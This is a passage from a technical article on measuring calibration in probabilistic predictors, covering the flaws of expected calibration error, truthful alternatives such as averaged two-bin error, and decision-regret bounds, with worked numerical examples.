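| 0.9 | 0.585 and 0.515 | 0.315 | 0 | 0.224 |
| 1 | 0.55 and 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 |

With ten bins, the ECE rises to 0.30, then drops to zero once both reports fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, because the average report and the event's frequency in that bin are both 0.55. Without bins, the ECE rises almost to 0.35 and drops to zero only when the two reports become identical. The Brier score rises steadily throughout. A predictor that hedges a little therefore does worse under both measures, and its ECE falls back to zero only if it hedges completely or almost completely.

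The decomposition of the Brier score explains the drop. While the reports differ, the predictor still separates the groups, so its resolution is 0.1225, and its calibration term approaches 0.1225 as the reports converge. When the reports are equal, both terms fall to zero. The Brier score subtracts resolution from the calibration term, so the jumps cancel and the score is continuous. ECE has no resolution term to offset its drop.

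ECE is discontinuous, so an arbitrarily small change in the reports can change it by a large amount. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an extreme case. Half the cases are certain to be positive, the other half are certain to be negative, and the predictor's input shows which is which. Reporting 0.5 for everything gives an ECE of zero. If the predictor instead reports 0.51 for the positive cases and 0.49 for the negative ones, its ECE jumps to 0.49, even though the reports are slightly closer to the outcomes and the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.24.

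Binning does not reliably remove the jump. With ten equal bins, 0.5 is the edge between two bins, so 0.49 and 0.51 fall on opposite sides and the binned ECE is also 0.49. With fifteen, 0.5 is in the middle of a bin, and the ECE stays at zero until the reports are more than about 0.03 from 0.5.

For data with finitely many kinds of case, Chidambaram and colleagues show that ECE can jump only where a predictor gives the same report to at least two kinds. It does jump if the true probabilities lie on both sides of the shared report, because errors that cancelled within the group stop cancelling when the group splits. Predictors with shared reports are a negligible fraction of all predictors, in the sense that reports drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never coincide. But they include every calibrated predictor that pools cases with different true probabilities.

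The discontinuity may matter little when researchers measure ordinary neural networks. Chidambaram and colleagues compared binned ECE with a smoothed, continuous version on pretrained image classifiers and found nearly identical results on three standard datasets. That evidence does not cover predictors designed to get a low ECE, an objective that can reward giving different questions the same confidence.

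### Replacing a classifier's confidence with its accuracy

Chidambaram and Ge tested this with a real model. Their method, mean replacement, measures a classifier's accuracy on held-out data and reports that number as its confidence in every answer. The classifier's answers don't change.

They classified images with a vision transformer, a type of neural network, and chose the most downloaded pretrained one in the public model library timm. The images came from the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They fitted the recalibration methods on 10,000 of these images and tested on the other 40,000.

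Chidambaram and Ge compared mean replacement with three standard methods. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number, histogram binning replaces the reports in each bin with the frequency observed there, and isotonic regression fits a curve that never decreases. They computed ECE with 15 bins, ACE (adaptive calibration error), whose bins hold equal numbers of cases, and SmoothECE, which averages over nearby reports instead of binning. All figures below are multiplied by 100, and the Brier score is the original version, which sums the squared errors over all classes.

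| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ACE | SmoothECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 85.14 | 9.42 | 9.44 | 9.44 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 5.46 | 2.60 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | 11.97 | 4.03 | infinite | 27.17 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | 8.13 | 4.48 | infinite | 24.13 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

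Mean replacement has the best scores by a wide margin on all three calibration measures. Its ECE is 0.18, against 2.59 for temperature scaling, and its accuracy is the same as the unmodified model's. But its log loss is more than twice that of temperature scaling, and its Brier score is the worst of the five.

The three calibration figures agree because every image gets the same confidence, which makes each figure the difference between accuracy on the held-out images and accuracy on the test images. That difference, 0.18 percentage points, is well within sampling noise for sets of this size. The low ECE therefore reflects how similar the two sets of images are, and it would have been about as low for any other classifier with similar accuracy on both sets.

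The log loss of 144.66 somewhat overstates the harm of a constant confidence. Log loss needs a probability for every class, so Chidambaram and Ge spread the remaining 15% evenly over the other 999 classes. That discards what the model knew about its second and third choices as well as its confidence in the first. When the top answer is wrong, the true class has a probability of only about 0.00015. The even spread accounts for about 103 of the 144.66, and the other 42 is the log loss of the constant confidence as a prediction of whether the answer is right. (The infinite values for histogram binning and isotonic regression have a different cause: both can give the true class a probability of zero.)

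The Brier split also shows why reporting accuracy next to ECE cannot reveal mean replacement, which reduces resolution to zero but leaves accuracy unchanged. Resolution is how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and neither accuracy nor ECE depends on it. Accuracy is the base rate for a model's confidence in its own answers, so it determines the uncertainty term, here 0.851 × 0.149 = 0.127, while ECE measures calibration.

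Chidambaram and Ge note that a ranking measure can also detect when every answer is given the same confidence. One such measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A constant confidence scores 0.5, the same as assigning confidences at random.

They repeated the test with three more ImageNet classifiers and with two smaller networks trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The next table compares temperature scaling with mean replacement, again with all figures multiplied by 100.

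| Model and dataset | ECE, scaling | ECE, replacement | Log loss, scaling | Log loss, replacement | Brier, scaling | Brier, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.97 | 0.28 | 88.63 | 185.48 | 28.69 | 35.48 |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 3.44 | 0.07 | 75.17 | 175.92 | 26.94 | 33.62 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 3.00 | 0.13 | 62.01 | 153.34 | 23.38 | 29.22 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 21.86 | 38.52 | 10.00 | 12.60 |
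| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 1.71 | 0.20 | 111.37 | 197.85 | 40.98 | 50.63 |

In all six tests, mean replacement had the lowest ECE and the highest Brier score of the five methods, including the unmodified model. The gap in ECE was smallest on CIFAR-10, where temperature scaling brought ECE below 1.

Chidambaram and Ge demonstrate a weakness of scoring only the confidence in the top answer, using a classifier that is always wrong. With 1,000 classes, it could give its wrong answer a probability just above 0.001 and spread the rest evenly over the other classes. Its confidence is then almost perfectly calibrated, and the Brier score of that confidence is close to zero, because the low confidence nearly matches its accuracy of zero. The Brier score over all the classes is close to 1. Measuring accuracy also reveals this classifier's failure, although it doesn't help detect mean replacement.

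Published work often reports accuracy and ECE together. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only these two metrics and close variants, including early studies of how well calibrated language models are when answering questions. They do not dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work confirmed, and their experiment does not show that any published method gets its low ECE by pooling. Temperature scaling, for example, lowered the vision transformer's log loss and Brier score as well as its ECE. But someone who saw only accuracy and ECE would have picked mean replacement over temperature scaling.

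## Finite samples, and calibration measures built to reward the truth

In the population, honest reports and a constant report of the base rate both have an ECE of zero. On a finite sample, however, noise often gives the honest predictor a higher ECE than the constant one. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to design calibration measures that do not penalize honesty in this way.

### Sampling noise in ECE

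In an extreme example from Hartline and colleagues, each case has its own true probability, drawn at random between 1/3 and 2/3, and an honest predictor reports it exactly. No two reports coincide, so without bins each report forms its own group, and the frequency in that group is the single outcome, 0 or 1. Every report differs from both 0 and 1 by at least 1/3, so the honest predictor's ECE is at least 1/3. The ECE averages about 0.48, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

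A predictor that always reports 0.5 puts every case in one group. Its ECE is the distance between 0.5 and the overall frequency of the event. This distance averages about 0.4/√T on a sample of T cases, which is 0.04 for 100 cases and 0.004 for 10,000. Always reporting 0.6 is miscalibrated, but its ECE of about 0.1 is still lower than the honest predictor's here.

Binning reduces this problem by putting many cases in each group, but does not remove it. In the even-spread example with 1,000 cases and ten equal-width bins, each bin has about 100 cases, and the honest reports in a bin add up to the expected number of events there. The actual number varies around that total, with a standard deviation of about 5 events in the middle bins and about 2 in the two end bins. The average standard deviation over the ten bins is 3.95. A roughly normal quantity differs from its mean by about 0.8 standard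 deviations on average, so the average gap is 3.15 events per bin, or 31.5 events across all ten. Dividing by 1,000 gives an expected ECE of about 0.0315.

The constant predictor puts all 1,000 cases in one bin. The number of events in that bin has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √1,000 = 15.8. The typical gap between the predicted and actual number of events is 12.6, so the expected ECE is 12.6 / 1,000 = 0.0126.

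The honest predictor's ECE grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins. With m bins, each bin has T/m cases and noise proportional to √(T/m). ECE adds the absolute values of the m gaps, so they don't cancel. The total is therefore proportional to m√(T/m) = √(mT), and dividing by T leaves √(m/T). For the constant predictor, m is effectively 1, which gives √(1/T). *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same two rates. Ten bins would raise the honest predictor's ECE by a factor of √10, or 3.2, if every bin were equally noisy. The actual factor is 2.5, because outcomes vary less when the true probability is near 0 or 1. With 100 bins, the honest predictor's ECE rises to about 0.10, and the constant predictor's stays at 0.0126.

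A larger sample shrinks both figures at the same rate, so the honest predictor's average ECE remains 2.5 times the constant predictor's. But a larger sample does help reveal miscalibrated predictors. With 1,000 cases, a predictor that always reports 0.52 has an expected ECE of about 0.022, which is still lower than the honest predictor's 0.0315. With 100,000 cases, its expected ECE is 0.02, while the honest predictor's is only 0.003.

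The constant predictor here needs no information about any outcome, whereas the forecaster who repeated 0.6 had to know her past record to repair it.

### Hiding which cases count

Haghtalab and colleagues proposed a way to measure how far a calibration measure is from rewarding honesty. They call a measure (α, β)-truthful if the honest forecaster's expected penalty is never more than α times the lowest penalty any forecaster could expect, plus β. A measure that makes honesty optimal is (1, 0)-truthful. Penalties are totals over all T reports, and the forecaster sees each outcome before making her next report. Under ECE, the honest forecaster's total grows in proportion to T on some sequences where another forecaster's total is zero. Under smooth calibration error, the honest total can grow like √T while another forecaster's total is zero.

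They propose subsampled smooth calibration error as a repair. Smooth calibration error is the largest weighted sum of the errors (outcome minus report) over all weightings that stay between −1 and 1 and change only gradually with the report. The subsampled version keeps each case with probability one half, computes the smooth calibration error of the remaining cases, and averages the result over all possible selections.

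Their blocks of three events, described earlier, show how this helps. The strategic forecaster offsets each coin toss by also reporting 0.5 for an event whose outcome she knows, so her two errors, +0.5 and −0.5, cancel in every block. Subsampling keeps exactly one of these errors half of the time, so the block contributes +0.5 or −0.5 with probability 1/4 each, and otherwise 0. An honest forecaster has a single error of +0.5 or −0.5 per block, which subsampling keeps half of the time. This gives the same three values with the same probabilities, so the two forecasters have equal expected penalties.

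Haghtalab and colleagues prove that subsampled smooth calibration error is (c, 0)-truthful for some constant c that does not depend on the events or the number of reports. A misreporter may still do better than an honest forecaster, but by at most a factor of c.

Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, asked whether a truthful measure could also protect people who act on the forecasts. They call a measure decision-theoretic if a low value guarantees that nobody who took the forecasts at face value would have done much better by acting on one constant forecast. They prove that a complete measure of this kind cannot be truthful, even approximately. On some sequence, the honest forecaster's total error is proportional to T, while another forecaster's is of order √T. The difficulty is that a tiny change in a forecast can change a decision, as it can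 when someone takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% and the forecast is near 50%.

Qiao and Zhao avoid most of the difficulty by assuming that a little random noise perturbs each true probability before the forecaster sees it, so the probabilities rarely fall exactly on a decision threshold. They then use a subsampled measure based on the largest imbalance, across all cut-offs, among reports at or below the cut-off. With noise of size c, this measure is truthful up to a factor of order √log(1/c) and a small additive term. If the events are independent, it is truthful up to a constant factor even without noise.

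Gokul and colleagues prove that no complete and sound measure of sequential forecasts can be exactly truthful. They report that two independent manuscripts by Dewasurendra contain related impossibility results. They also construct a measure that is nearly truthful. They start from smooth calibration error, averaged over the reports, subtract an allowance for sampling noise, and count any negative result as zero. Honest reports then almost always score zero, so a misreporter has almost nothing to gain.

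They also add the average Brier score with a small weight. Without it, the ratio of the honest forecaster's error to the best achievable error could still be large if both were close to zero. The Brier term prevents this because no forecaster can expect a better Brier score than the honest one. The ratio is then at most 1 plus a term that shrinks almost exponentially as T grows.

The resulting measure is coarse at ordinary sample sizes. Gokul and colleagues analyse versions in which the allowance and the Brier weight are both T^(−a), for any a between 0 and 1/2. With a = 1/4 and T = 10,000 cases, both are 0.1. Any smooth calibration error below 0.1 then counts as zero, so only the Brier score determines the ranking of predictors below that limit.

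### Averaged two-bin error

An exactly truthful measure is possible if the predictor must submit all its reports before seeing any outcomes, as when someone tests a model on a fixed set of questions. Hartline and colleagues proposed the first one that is also complete and sound, the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB. It splits the cases at a threshold q into those with reports below q and those with reports of q or more. Its value is

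ATB = average over q of [(Σ (r − y) over reports below q)² + (Σ (r − y) over the rest)²] / T²,

where q is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Two bins with a fixed boundary would miss a lot of miscalibration, because errors of opposite sign could cancel within a bin. Averaging over every boundary prevents this. If the errors below q sum to zero for every q, they also sum to zero at each report value, as calibration requires.

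The proof of truthfulness relies on the fact that the variances of independent quantities add. Take any division of the cases into bins, and let S be the sum of r − y within one bin. Its mean is Σ(r − p), and its variance is Σp(1 − p), where p is the true probability of each case. The expected square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

expected S² = (Σ(r − p))² + Σ p(1 − p).

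Adding this up over the bins and dividing by T² gives

expected error = (1/T²) Σ over bins (Σ(r − p))² + (1/T²) Σ over all cases p(1 − p).

The last term, the noise term, covers every case once, so it is the same for any bins and any reports. The other term is never negative, and it is zero if every report equals the true probability. Honest reporting therefore minimizes the expected error for each threshold q, and so for the average over thresholds. This holds however the bins depend on the reports, as long as they do not depend on the outcomes.

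The proof relies on two differences between ATB and ordinary binned calibration error. The first is that ATB squares the sums. Standard deviations do not add as variances do. If two bins have standard deviations of 3 and 4 events, those add up to 7, but the standard deviation of the merged bin is only 5. A measure that adds up absolute gaps therefore rewards merging bins.

The other is that ATB does not divide by the size of each bin. The usual squared version of ECE squares the average gap in a bin and weights it by the bin's share of the cases, which gives S²/(Tn) for a bin with n cases. With honest reports, the expected value of this is the average of p(1 − p) in the bin, divided by T. So a bin with ten cases contributes about as much noise as a bin with a thousand, and a predictor can reduce the total by using fewer bins. Without the division, a bin's noise is proportional to the number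 of cases in it, and merging bins leaves the total unchanged.

The next table gives expected values for the even-spread example, again with 1,000 randomly drawn cases and ten bins.

| Measure | Honest reports | Constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0315 | 0.0126 |
| Squared gaps, weighted by bin share | 0.00167 | 0.00025 |
| Squared sums, no division by bin size | 0.00017 | 0.00025 |

Dropping the division lowers the honest predictor's figure by a factor of ten, because that predictor uses ten bins. The constant predictor uses only one bin, so its figure does not change. ATB gives the same two values as the last row.

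Hartline and colleagues also describe a smaller change to ordinary practice, which is to put the same number of cases in every bin and break ties at random. Dividing by bin size then just multiplies the whole measure by a constant, so squared binned error is truthful without further changes. In the table's example, a constant predictor would no longer avoid the noise of ten bins, because the random tie-breaking would spread its cases over all of them.

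Unlike ECE, ATB does not jump when two equal reports separate slightly. It changes by at most six times the average change in the reports. It is also easy to compute by sorting the reports and keeping running totals.

The guarantee depends on the predictor having no feedback. The forecaster who has reported 0.6 ten times and seen five events can lower her expected ATB by misreporting when the next event has a true probability of 0.8. Her expected ATB is 0.0096 if she reports 0.8 and 0.0066 if she repeats 0.6.

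### More than two possible answers

Lu and colleagues extend the variance argument to classifiers with many classes. The argument applies directly when calibration is measured for each class's probability separately or for the whole distribution at once.

It fails for the confidence in the top answer, because the predictor also chooses which answer that is. Suppose a question has four possible answers with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. An honest predictor names the first answer with a confidence of 0.5, so its noise term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Another predictor gives the second answer slightly more than 0.25 and the other three slightly less. It names the second answer, is right a quarter of the time, and has a noise term of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A measure based only on the top answer would rank this predictor above the honest one, which is right twice as often.

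Lu and colleagues correct this by adding the fraction of wrong answers, divided by T. If the named answer has true probability p and the confidence matches it, the case now contributes p(1 − p) + (1 − p) = 1 − p², which falls as p rises. In the example, the honest predictor's figure becomes 0.75 and the other's 0.9375. A predictor now does best by naming the most likely answer and reporting its true probability. The added term is at most 1/T, so the measure still goes to zero as T grows for every predictor whose confidence is calibrated.

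### What truthfulness buys

Truthfulness requires that no other reports do better than honest ones, but it allows ties. For a fixed set of cases, a constant equal to their average true probability ties with the truth under ATB, because its errors r − p also sum to zero. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two cases have true probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Honest reports and a constant 0.5 both have an expected ATB of 0.09375. Smooth calibration error penalizes honesty in the same example, with an expected value of 0.234 for the honest reports and 0.188 for the constant.

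The honest and constant predictors no longer tie if the cases are a random sample and the predictor must choose its reporting function beforehand. In the two-group example, the share of questions from each group varies from sample to sample, so the average true probability of a sample is rarely exactly 0.55. That variation adds 0.1225/T to the constant predictor's expected ATB. Hartline and colleagues prove that every calibrated predictor's expected ATB equals its Brier score divided by T, which is 0.125/T for the honest predictor and 0.2475/T for the constant one.

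Their claim that ATB is strictly truthful applies to this setting. They prove that, for every sample size, the true probabilities are the only reports that minimize expected error, provided the report for each case depends on that case alone. A predictor that sees the whole batch before reporting can still do as well as one that reports the true probabilities, by reporting the batch's average true probability for every case.

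Strict truthfulness requires only that honest prediction have a lower expected error at each sample size, so its advantage can shrink toward zero as the sample grows, as it does here. The same must happen under any complete measure. This follows from the definition of completeness, though it is not a theorem in the paper. The honest predictor and the one that always predicts the base rate are both calibrated, so under a complete measure both expected errors go to zero, and so does the difference between them.

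Multiplying ATB by T would keep the difference at 0.1225, but the measure would no longer be complete, because its expected value for calibrated predictors would be the Brier score.

Sampling noise makes the small advantage harder to detect. In the two-group example, both the advantage and the noise in ATB shrink in proportion to 1/T, so a larger sample does not make the ranking more reliable. Under a normal approximation, the constant predictor has the lower ATB in about 42% of large samples. The Brier score separates the two predictors far better. With 100 cases, the expected difference in Brier score is 0.1225, already about five times the standard deviation of that difference.

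Truthfulness also does not settle how a measure ranks two dishonest predictors. The proof that Hartline and colleagues give for random samples leads to an exact formula:

expected ATB = Brier score / T + (1 − 1/T) × population ATB.

The Brier term can dominate on a small sample, but only miscalibration counts on a large one. The predictor that reports 0.95 and 0.25 instead of 0.9 and 0.2 has a population ATB of 0.0016, while the constant predictor's is zero. The next table gives the expected ATB of each predictor in the two-group example, multiplied by 1,000.

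| Cases | Honest | Constant | Slightly too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 24.8 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.48 | 2.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.248 | 1.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.0125 | 0.0248 | 1.64 |

With 75 or more cases, ATB ranks the constant predictor above the slightly high one, as ECE does in the population. The slightly high predictor's Brier score is about half the constant predictor's at every sample size. A truthful calibration measure thus removes the reward for dishonest reports, but it can still rank an informative, slightly miscalibrated predictor below one that gives every case the same forecast.

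Truthful measures give more useful rankings when all the predictors are close to calibrated. Lu and colleagues prove that, among calibrated predictors, a more informative one never has a higher expected truthful error. They tested this in practice on nine image classifiers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. They saved versions of each classifier throughout training, applied temperature scaling to every version, and compared calibration error with the misclassification rate.

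With the usual calibration error for the top answer, changing only the number of bins could reverse the relationship and make better classifiers appear less calibrated. With the truthful measures, lower classification error went with lower calibration error across the bin counts tested. The theory predicts this stability, since the expected truthful error of a calibrated predictor is a proper score divided by the number of cases. The ranking therefore mostly reflects that score. Lu and colleagues warn that the ranking may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, because their confidence can remain poorly calibrated, and miscalibration may then outweigh differences in the proper score.

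## What calibration error tells someone who must decide

A person who acts on a forecast often has only the reported probability to rely on, so she needs to know whether she can treat a report of 0.7 as a probability of 0.7. The strongest reason to measure calibration error is that it bears directly on this question. Recent theory also uses it to bound how much she can lose.

### Regret from taking reports at face value

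In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) describe a forecaster who predicts rain with probability 0.4 on half of all days and 0.6 on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days when the forecast is 0.4 and on 80% of the days when it is 0.6. Someone who keeps records will learn to read 0.4 as 0.2 and 0.6 as 0.8.

Whether this helps her depends on the decision. If she takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not, she acts the same way under either reading. But if she covers a building site whenever the chance of rain is above 30%, the new reading would save her from covering it unnecessarily on days when the forecast is 0.4.

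To define the loss, let U(a, p) be the expected payoff of action a when the event has probability p, and let a(p) be the best action at that probability. A user who takes a report r at face value chooses a(r). If a fraction w of cases gets the report r, and the event happens in a fraction q of them, then

decision regret = Σ w [U(a(q), q) − U(a(r), q)].

This is the extra payoff per case she would have earned by replacing each report with the frequency of the event among the cases given that report. Since a(q) is the best action for the group, no other fixed rule for reinterpreting the reports could have earned her more. If the reports are calibrated, q equals r for every report and the regret is zero.

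*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states that reports are calibrated if and only if nobody who relies solely on them has any swap regret, whatever the decision. A user who has other information may still do better by combining it with a calibrated report.

### The bound from ECE

A short argument limits the regret. Suppose the best and worst possible payoffs differ by R. If the probability of the event moves from r to q, the expected payoff of any one action changes by at most R|q − r|. At probability r, the chosen action a(r) is at least as good as a(q). Moving to q can lower the payoff of a(r) and raise that of a(q), each by at most R|q − r|, so a(q) ends up ahead by at most 2R|q − r|. Averaging over the groups gives

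decision regret ≤ 2R × ECE.

If the best and worst payoffs are $100 apart and the ECE is 0.01, acting as if the reported probabilities were correct costs at most $2 per decision on average. This limit holds even if the forecaster doesn't know what the decision is.

Hu and Wu use payoffs between 0 and 1, so their constant is 2. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) uses payoffs between −1 and 1, so its constant is 4. It also measures regret against a different benchmark, the payoff from acting on the base rate every time. Acting on recalibrated reports always earns at least that much, so the bound holds for both benchmarks.

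The bound holds for exact ECE, which uses one group for each reported value, but not for binned ECE. When the predictor in the two-group example hedged nine tenths of the way, to 0.585 and 0.515, its ten-bin ECE was zero. A user who acts only on reports above 0.7 would never act, although the event happens in 90% of the cases where the report is 0.585.

The bound is also often loose, because miscalibration causes regret in a single-threshold decision only when the threshold lies between the report and the frequency. The rain forecaster's ECE is 0.2, yet the umbrella carrier has no regret. In another example from Hu and Wu, applied to 10,000 cases, the predictor uses 100 evenly spaced values, each 0.01 too high. The ECE is 0.01, but the largest regret over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1 is at most 0.0008, because only the reports next to a threshold can change an action.

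Hu and Wu call this largest regret the calibration decision loss and prove that it is at least the square of the ECE. An ECE of 0.2 therefore means that some decision with payoffs in that range has a regret of at least 0.04.

### What a proper score leaves unclear

A Brier score of 0.25 can come from honest reports of 0.5 on a fair coin, or from reports of 1 for events that happen 75% of the time. A user can safely take the coin forecasts at face value. But if she gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 4 for a wrong one, trusting the reports of 1 would lose her an average of 0.25 points per question, because answering gains points on average only when the probability of being right is above 0.8. The ECE is 0 for the coin forecasts and 0.25 for the reports of 1, whereas the Brier score is the same for both because it combines miscalibration with the difficulty of the questions.

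A better Brier score also doesn't guarantee better decisions for every user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this with a forecaster who always reports 0 or 1 for an event that happens half the time. Each report is right 80% of the time, so her Brier score is 0.2, which is better than the 0.25 she would get by always reporting the base rate.

They then offer the user a bet. Backing the event wins 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, while betting against it loses 0.9 if it happens and wins 0.1 if it doesn't. Backing the event is profitable on average whenever its probability is above 0.1. Someone who knows only the base rate backs it every time and earns 0.4 per round. Someone who trusts the forecaster bets against it after every report of 0 and earns only 0.3. If she had read those reports as 0.2, which is how often the event actually follows them, she would also have earned 0.4.

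A calibrated forecaster never leaves a user worse off than the base rate would. But Kleinberg and colleagues show that, whichever bounded proper scoring rule is used, a forecaster can match the base rate's score and still leave some user worse off.

### Answering or abstaining

A single decision shows the guarantee's limit. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 7/3, and abstaining earns 0. An answer that has probability p of being right has an expected payoff of p − (7/3)(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.7. The table applies this to the two-group example, where answers are right 90% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second.

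| Predictor | First group | Second group | Payoff per question | Decision regret | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.9 and 0.2) | answer | abstain | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant (0.55) | abstain | abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly too high (0.95 and 0.25) | answer | abstain | 0.333 | 0 | 0.05 |

Answers in the first group, which contains half of the questions, earn 0.9 − 0.1 × 7/3 = 0.667 on average. The user of the constant reports abstains and earns nothing, but she has no regret, because no other use of those reports would earn more. Answering every question would lose 0.5 per question, and she cannot tell from a constant report of 0.55 which ones to answer. Zero regret means only that she could not do better with the reports than by taking them at face value, however little information they contain.

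A forecaster can give this guarantee even if she knows nothing about the events, because she can become calibrated by adjusting her forecasts to offset her past errors. Hu and Wu give such a procedure, which is randomized and keeps the expected calibration decision loss to the order of log T/√T over T rounds, even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

The small miscalibration does matter for some decisions. Changing the cost of a wrong answer moves the threshold, with the following payoffs per question.

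| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Honest | Constant | Slightly too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.417 |
| 2.33 | 0.70 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 11.5 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

With a threshold of 0.92, the user trusts the reports of 0.95 and answers questions she should leave alone. She does better with the constant predictor at thresholds between 0.9 and 0.95, worse from 0.25 to 0.9, and equally well at all others.

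The Brier score amounts to an average of losses over such thresholds. Suppose that, at threshold t, the loss is t for acting when the event doesn't happen and 1 − t for failing to act when it does. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss from a report r is r²/2 when the event doesn't happen and (1 − r)²/2 when it does, which is half its Brier score. Kleinberg and colleagues show that other bounded proper rules weight the thresholds differently. The constant predictor has a higher Brier score (0.2475) than the slightly high one (0.1275), which reflects the wider range of thresholds at which the constant reports do worse.

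Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a user's payoff, as a function of the report and the outcome, is a proper scoring rule in which higher scores are better. Her expected payoff is highest when the report is the true probability, because she then picks the best action. A forecaster whose pay rises with the user's payoff therefore has no reason to misreport.

Regret doesn't have this property. It is the gap between her payoff and what she would have earned from recalibrated reports, and pooling can close the gap by lowering what the recalibrated reports would have earned. Qiao and Zhao draw a similar contrast for regret against the base rate. A forecaster does best by being honest when the goal is to maximize a user's payoff, but may have to misreport to minimize the worst regret of any user.

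Regret can even rise when the reports improve. In the earlier example, the ECE jumped when reports of 0.5 became 0.51 for certain successes and 0.49 for certain failures. A user with the 0.7 threshold abstains and earns nothing both before and after the change, but her regret rises from zero to 0.5 per question because the new reports contain information she could use if she learned what they meant.

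### Sharpness subject to calibration

One way to keep the guarantee without rewarding uninformative reports is to require calibration first, then choose the most informative predictor that meets the requirement. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose the principle of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes.

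They study forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a quantity such as wind speed. In their simulation, every outcome is a normal random number with variance 1 around a mean that changes from round to round. The ideal forecaster knows the mean. The climatological forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, which has variance 2, and issues it every time. Two others know the mean but distort their forecasts. One mixes in a shifted copy of the true distribution, and the other chooses at random among three faulty forecasts.

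| Forecaster | Outcomes inside 90% intervals | Average width of those intervals | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |
| Shifted mixture | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Random choice of three | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |

Over 10,000 rounds, the usual calibration check, based on where outcomes fall within the forecast distributions, could not distinguish the four forecasters. Interval width and the log score, a proper scoring rule, did distinguish them, and both ranked the ideal forecaster first and the climatological one last.

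For yes-or-no events, one measure of sharpness is the average of r(1 − r), where lower values are sharper. If a predictor is exactly calibrated, each r equals the frequency q in its group, so the calibration term of the Brier score is zero and this average equals the whole score. Among exactly calibrated predictors, the sharpest therefore has the lowest Brier score.

The two approaches differ when calibration is only approximate. A strict requirement rules out the slightly high predictor and keeps the constant one, even though the slightly high reports are more useful at most thresholds where the two differ. A looser requirement encourages exaggeration. If an ECE of up to 0.05 is acceptable, reports of 0.95 and 0.15 qualify, and they count as sharper than the honest reports because their average r(1 − r) is 0.0875 rather than 0.125. But their Brier score is 0.1275, slightly worse than the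 honest predictor's.

Sampling noise makes it even harder to choose a tolerance. In the even-spread example with 1,000 cases and ten bins, the honest predictor would usually fail an ECE limit of 0.02, while one that always reports 0.5 would usually meet it.

Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that maximizing sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to ideal forecasting, but they deliberately state this loosely. They show that it fails if the calibration requirement is too weak, because a forecaster can meet one such requirement exactly with forecasts that have a lower total variance than the true distributions. They recommend ranking competing forecasters with proper scoring rules, which assess calibration and sharpness together.

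A proper score doesn't require a separate tolerance for miscalibration, because it already weighs miscalibration against resolution. Under the Brier score, a predictor whose calibration term rises by 0.0025 still scores better overall if its resolution rises by more than that. But the scoring rule determines this trade-off, and a user whose decision threshold is 0.92 might want a different one.

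## How calibration error is turned into a training loss

Log loss already weighs calibration against resolution. Adding a calibration error to the training loss gives calibration more weight, but the added term has to work with gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn. In gradient descent, a program works out how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. This requires a loss that changes smoothly with the reports, which binned ECE does not do.

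### Why binned ECE gives a poor gradient

In an example with ten equal-width bins, two cases have reports of 0.59 and 0.65, and the event happens only in the first. The cases fall in different bins, with gaps of 0.41 and 0.65, so the ECE is the average, 0.53. Raising the first report to 0.61 puts both cases in the same bin. The average report there is 0.63 and the event rate is 0.5, so the ECE drops to 0.13. Extrapolating from the slope of the ECE at 0.59 gives a drop of only 0.01 for this change.

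As Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021) point out in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, bin membership, as a function of the report, has zero slope inside a bin and no defined slope at its edges. Software can still compute a gradient from the mean report in each bin. But that gradient pushes every report in a bin by the same amount, down if their mean is above the observed frequency of events and up if it is below, and ignores the effect of a report crossing an edge.

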